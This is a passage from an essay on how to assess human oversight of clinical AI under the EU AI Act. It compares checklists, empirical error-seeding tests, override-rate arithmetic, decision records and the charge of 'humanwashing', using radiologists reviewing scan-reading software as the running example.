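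Checklists are cheap, and a small company can use one without hiring a psychologist. But an auditor can tick every item even when overseers miss most errors. Adding items, such as rules on overseers' skills or shift lengths, does not fully solve this, because the list could grow forever. Someone also has to decide how often to repeat the assessment.

An empirical test measures effectiveness directly, but it requires people who know how to design and interpret such studies. Its results may not apply elsewhere. A test in a university hospital provides little evidence about a clinic with one radiologist, and a software update or staff change could make even the local result out of date. Langer and colleagues add that reliable conclusions often need several studies, which few hospitals could afford for each product.

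They suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test when the checklist does not give a clear enough result. For clinical AI, it might be better to decide whether to test based on how much harm an unnoticed error could do. Software that rules out cancer should be tested even if it meets every item on the checklist, while the checklist might be enough for a tool that only flags blurred images.

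Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. Their position paper has no new data, so it does not show how often ineffective oversight passes a checklist, but the experiments on doctors who use AI show that this could easily happen.

An assessor needs to know what "effective" means before testing whether oversight is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a radiologist who uses scan-reading software.

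| Condition | What the radiologist needs | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal power** | Her rejection of a mark changes what happens to the patient | Reject a mark on a test case and follow it to the final report |
| **Epistemic access** | She knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response | Ask about the software's weaknesses, and measure her catch rate |
| **Self-control** | She can keep her attention on the task and carry out her decision | Examine workloads, breaks and interruptions |
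| **Fitting intentions** | She wants to prevent harm, not merely to finish the list | Look at what the hospital's targets and pay reward |

Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or the option to make decisions that the organisation ignores by default. Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer, as when supervising a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

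Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This connects procedural oversight to the philosophical theory of meaningful human control. A radiologist who has too little time to understand what she is approving would be an ineffective overseer, and it would also be unfair to hold her fully responsible. They even treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. Their definition centres on reducing risk, however, so it covers the case of the frail patient who refuses an anticoagulant only if treating her against her wishes counts as a risk.

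The knowledge condition is hard to assess separately from results. Sterz and colleagues require only that the overseer know enough to achieve her aims, and the best sign that a radiologist knows enough to catch errors is that she catches them. The four conditions are therefore more useful for explaining a poor catch rate than as a substitute for measuring it. Training may help a radiologist who misses errors because she does not know about the blind spot, but it probably will not help one who misses them because she is exhausted.

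### Why the override rate cannot identify a good reviewer

Hospitals can calculate an override rate from their logs at almost no cost, so they may be tempted to use it as a measure of oversight. A short calculation shows why this does not work. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Then, as shares of all cases:

final errors = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

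overrides = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The reviewer overrides an output when she corrects a wrong one or changes a correct one to a wrong one. The final errors are these wrong changes plus the wrong outputs she accepted.

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% |
| False override rate | 2% | 0.5% |
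| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, out of 950 | 19 | about 5 |
| **Overrides** | **39** | **about 40** |
| **Final errors** | **49** | **about 20** |

Both reviewers override about 4% of outputs, so a manager who saw only that figure would think they were equally good. Without any review, the 1,000 cases would contain 50 errors. Reviewer A reduces that number by one, and Reviewer B reduces it by about 30. A reviewer who overrode 39 outputs at random would have the same override rate as Reviewer A but leave about 85 errors.

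Reviewer A's poor performance is realistic. The physicians who used CORA did worse than Reviewer A on both rates, though their task was closer to an exam than to routine review.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every output is clearly right or wrong.
- Overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a correct one always creates an error.
- All errors matter equally.
- Both reviewers see equally difficult cases, and their rates stay the same throughout.

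Assuming that every justified override leads to the right answer favors the reviewers. If only half of Reviewer A's did, she would leave 59 errors, more than the software would make by itself. Treating all errors as equal could be unfair to her if the 20 she corrected were missed cancers and the 19 she introduced were unnecessary follow-up scans. The formula also counts it as a false override when a reviewer respects a patient's informed refusal.

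Review reduces errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With 5% of outputs wrong, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false override rate, and Reviewer A only just manages this at 20 times. If a software update cut the error rate to 1%, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the false override rate. Reviewer A would then turn 10 errors into about 26, while Reviewer B would still reduce them to about 8. Human review that a hospital approved one year could therefore be harmful the next, even with the same staff, training records and override button.

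Checking whether each override was justified would help, since about half of Reviewer A's overrides were right, compared with nearly nine in ten of Reviewer B's. But it would not reveal the 30 wrong outputs that Reviewer A accepted or the 15 that Reviewer B accepted. Finding those requires checking cases in which the reviewer and the software agreed.

### What better evidence would cost

A hospital could test its reviewers by planting errors for them to catch, as researchers do in experiments. AESIA's guide recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their products for this. In its example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. Hospitals would use the mode before introducing a product and during training. AESIA would allow it only in test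 environments, because a planted error in live care could harm a patient.

A hospital would need roughly 40 seeded errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of telling Reviewer A from Reviewer B by their catch rates. If it kept the realistic rate of one wrong output in 20, each reviewer would have to read 800 cases, which would take about 11 hours at the average pace in the German mammography programme. The hospital could cut this to just over an hour by making half of the outputs wrong, but reviewers would soon realise that the software was unreliable and check it more carefully than usual.

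Reviewers may also be more careful when they know they are being tested. A hospital could avoid this by adding invented patients to the normal worklist and revealing each one as soon as the radiologist signed the report. No real patient would receive a false result, although real patients would wait slightly longer. This goes further than AESIA recommends, and the hospital would have to ensure that no report on an invented patient could enter a real record. Staff representatives might object to secret tests if managers could use the results to discipline people.

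Outcome audits are valuable because they measure real errors made under real conditions. But cancer may take months or years to become apparent, and patients with a "normal" result seldom have a biopsy, so missed tumours are the errors an audit is most likely to overlook. Asking experts to reread a random sample is quicker, but they would have to reread about 600 cases from each reviewer to distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer B by their final errors. Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error in treatment decisions, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did.

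A better record of each decision could help investigators after a patient is harmed. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) describes a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what she saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation, what confidence score it displayed, and whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem, another participant, replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision and cannot be reconstructed later if the system does not capture them then.

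The distinction is useful, although these are practitioners' opinions and Phiri promotes a commercial-sounding framework for such records. In the case of the missed tumour, a saved copy of the screen would show whether the software's warning was visible when the radiologist signed. It could protect her if the warning was hidden and count against her if it was visible.

Software can save what was on a clinician's screen without taking any of her time, though storing so much patient data costs money and creates a privacy risk. Recording her reasons takes longer. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 cases need more than five and a half hours, so a hospital might ask for reasons only in a random sample of decisions. Even a complete record proves only what she had the chance to see, and a reason she writes after deciding may not be why she made the decision.

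### Testing meaningful human control

A hospital could test more of the demands of meaningful human control than their abstract language suggests, although some are too vague to test. The table covers the two conditions of the philosophical theory, then the five requirements of Omeljančiuk and colleagues.

| Demand | What someone could test | What needs judgement in each case |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Whether the system's behaviour changes when a relevant fact or wish changes | Whose reasons were relevant |
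| Tracing | Whether a particular person can explain the known failures and accepts responsibility for them | Whether it is fair to hold that person responsible |
| Primacy of clinical judgement | Whether doctors' decisions vary with patients' values | Whether the decision suited this patient |
| No forced automation | The clicks, time and penalties involved in accepting and rejecting | Whether this doctor felt free to disagree |
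| Traceability and explainability | Whether clinicians know what the tool assumes | Whether they knew enough for this decision |
| Transparency towards patients | Whether patients knew that AI had contributed | Whether this patient understood enough to take part |
| Clinical authority over tools | Whether clinicians can work without a tool | Whether declining to use it was reasonable here |

Forced automation is probably the easiest to test. An assessor can compare how long it takes to accept an output and to reject one, then check whether the hospital penalises staff for rejecting too many. This is no harder than checking that an override button exists, and it gives better evidence of whether staff will use the button.

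Even clinical judgement is partly testable. Suppose actors play two versions of the 84-year-old with atrial fibrillation. The medical facts and the AI's recommendation are identical, but one patient fears a stroke most and the other, after a full explanation, still considers a serious bleed three times as bad as a stroke. A separate group of 20 doctors sees each version. If 18 doctors in the first group and 17 in the second prescribe an anticoagulant, the patient's values have made almost no difference. The test shows whether doctors respond to what patients want, without anyone having to decide the right treatment for either patient.

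Such a test is expensive, and doctors may listen more carefully to an actor than to a real patient at the end of a long day. Its results also describe a group of doctors, so they cannot establish whether one doctor made the right decision for a particular patient. To establish that, someone would have to read the notes, talk to the doctor and the patient, and judge whether the doctor understood the patient's concerns. Cases are already judged this way in medical complaints, peer reviews and negligence trials. These methods are slow, and competent judges can disagree. They also can be used only after the decision, so a notified body cannot use them to approve a product before sale.

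Meaningful human control therefore provides some good questions for testing a hospital's arrangements, but a regulator would struggle to make the standard's central requirement a condition for market access.

### The case for procedure and the charge of humanwashing

Procedural duties are easier to enforce because an inspector can identify a breach. If the overseer has no training, or the software offers no way to reject its output, the hospital or provider cannot easily argue that compliance is a matter of interpretation. A company also knows in advance what it must do. It would be hard to justify a large fine for failing to respond to "relevant human reasons" if nobody had agreed beforehand which reasons were relevant.

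Uniform duties also give patients in a small clinic the same minimum protection as those in a famous hospital. When evidence takes a standard form, authorities can compare products, and a patient's lawyer can ask a court for a document that the law required someone to keep.

There is also a theoretical argument for relying on documents. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* draws on meta-regulation, in which a regulator that cannot prescribe every detail requires companies to produce evidence for it to review. No authority has enough staff to observe every radiologist, so it must rely partly on what providers and hospitals record. The paper proposes such records for each stage of a product's life but does not yet test whether they distinguish good oversight from bad.

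Applying a rule uniformly causes problems when it fits a product badly. AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, although Article 14 itself is more flexible. In AESIA's example, a doctor validates each insulin dose that the software proposes. This is sensible for software that proposes an occasional dose, but not for a pump that adjusts itself every five minutes.

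A more fundamental objection is that mentioning a "human in the loop" can make a system seem safe without disclosing what the human can do. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase suggests a control loop, such as when a person steers a robot, sees the result and adjusts. Most decision software has no such loop. A radiologist who accepts a wrong output may never learn what happened to the patient, and so have no chance to correct her approach.

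Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the human has no evident effect on the decision, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. They also cite Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies can let public bodies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Adding a human can also bring a legal benefit, since it may take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

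By this test, much of the evidence in a compliance file would support humanwashing if presented as proof of safety. Reviewer A could have a certificate, a job description and a steady record of overrides even if patients would be almost as well off without her review. Better paperwork could worsen the problem by making her supervision look more convincing.

The objection to what people claim on the basis of compliance documents does not show that the documents are worthless. A radiologist needs an override button to correct the software, even though the button is not enough, and abolishing the duty to provide one would not make oversight more effective. Wilson and colleagues' test could also be unfair to a small clinic that has never had the money to prove that its doctors review outputs well. A doctor who explains a result to a frightened patient may do a great deal of good without changing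 any output.

Supporters of meaningful human control can be criticized for the same reason. A hospital that says its software is "under meaningful human control" because a clinician signs every report makes a stronger claim than a hospital that says it complies with Article 14, but has no better evidence. Hille and colleagues' warning about the labelling gap applies here.

Regulators could reduce humanwashing while keeping the advantages of procedure by requiring some results as evidence. They could make providers of software for high-risk diagnoses report the catch rate and false override rate of typical users, the number of errors in the test, and how those errors were chosen. Hospitals could repeat a smaller version of the test after major updates. Because a provider might plant errors that are easy to spot, an independent body would have to choose them and keep them secret. Hospitals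 that could not afford the test could still describe their training and staffing accurately, but they should not tell patients that human review makes the software safe.
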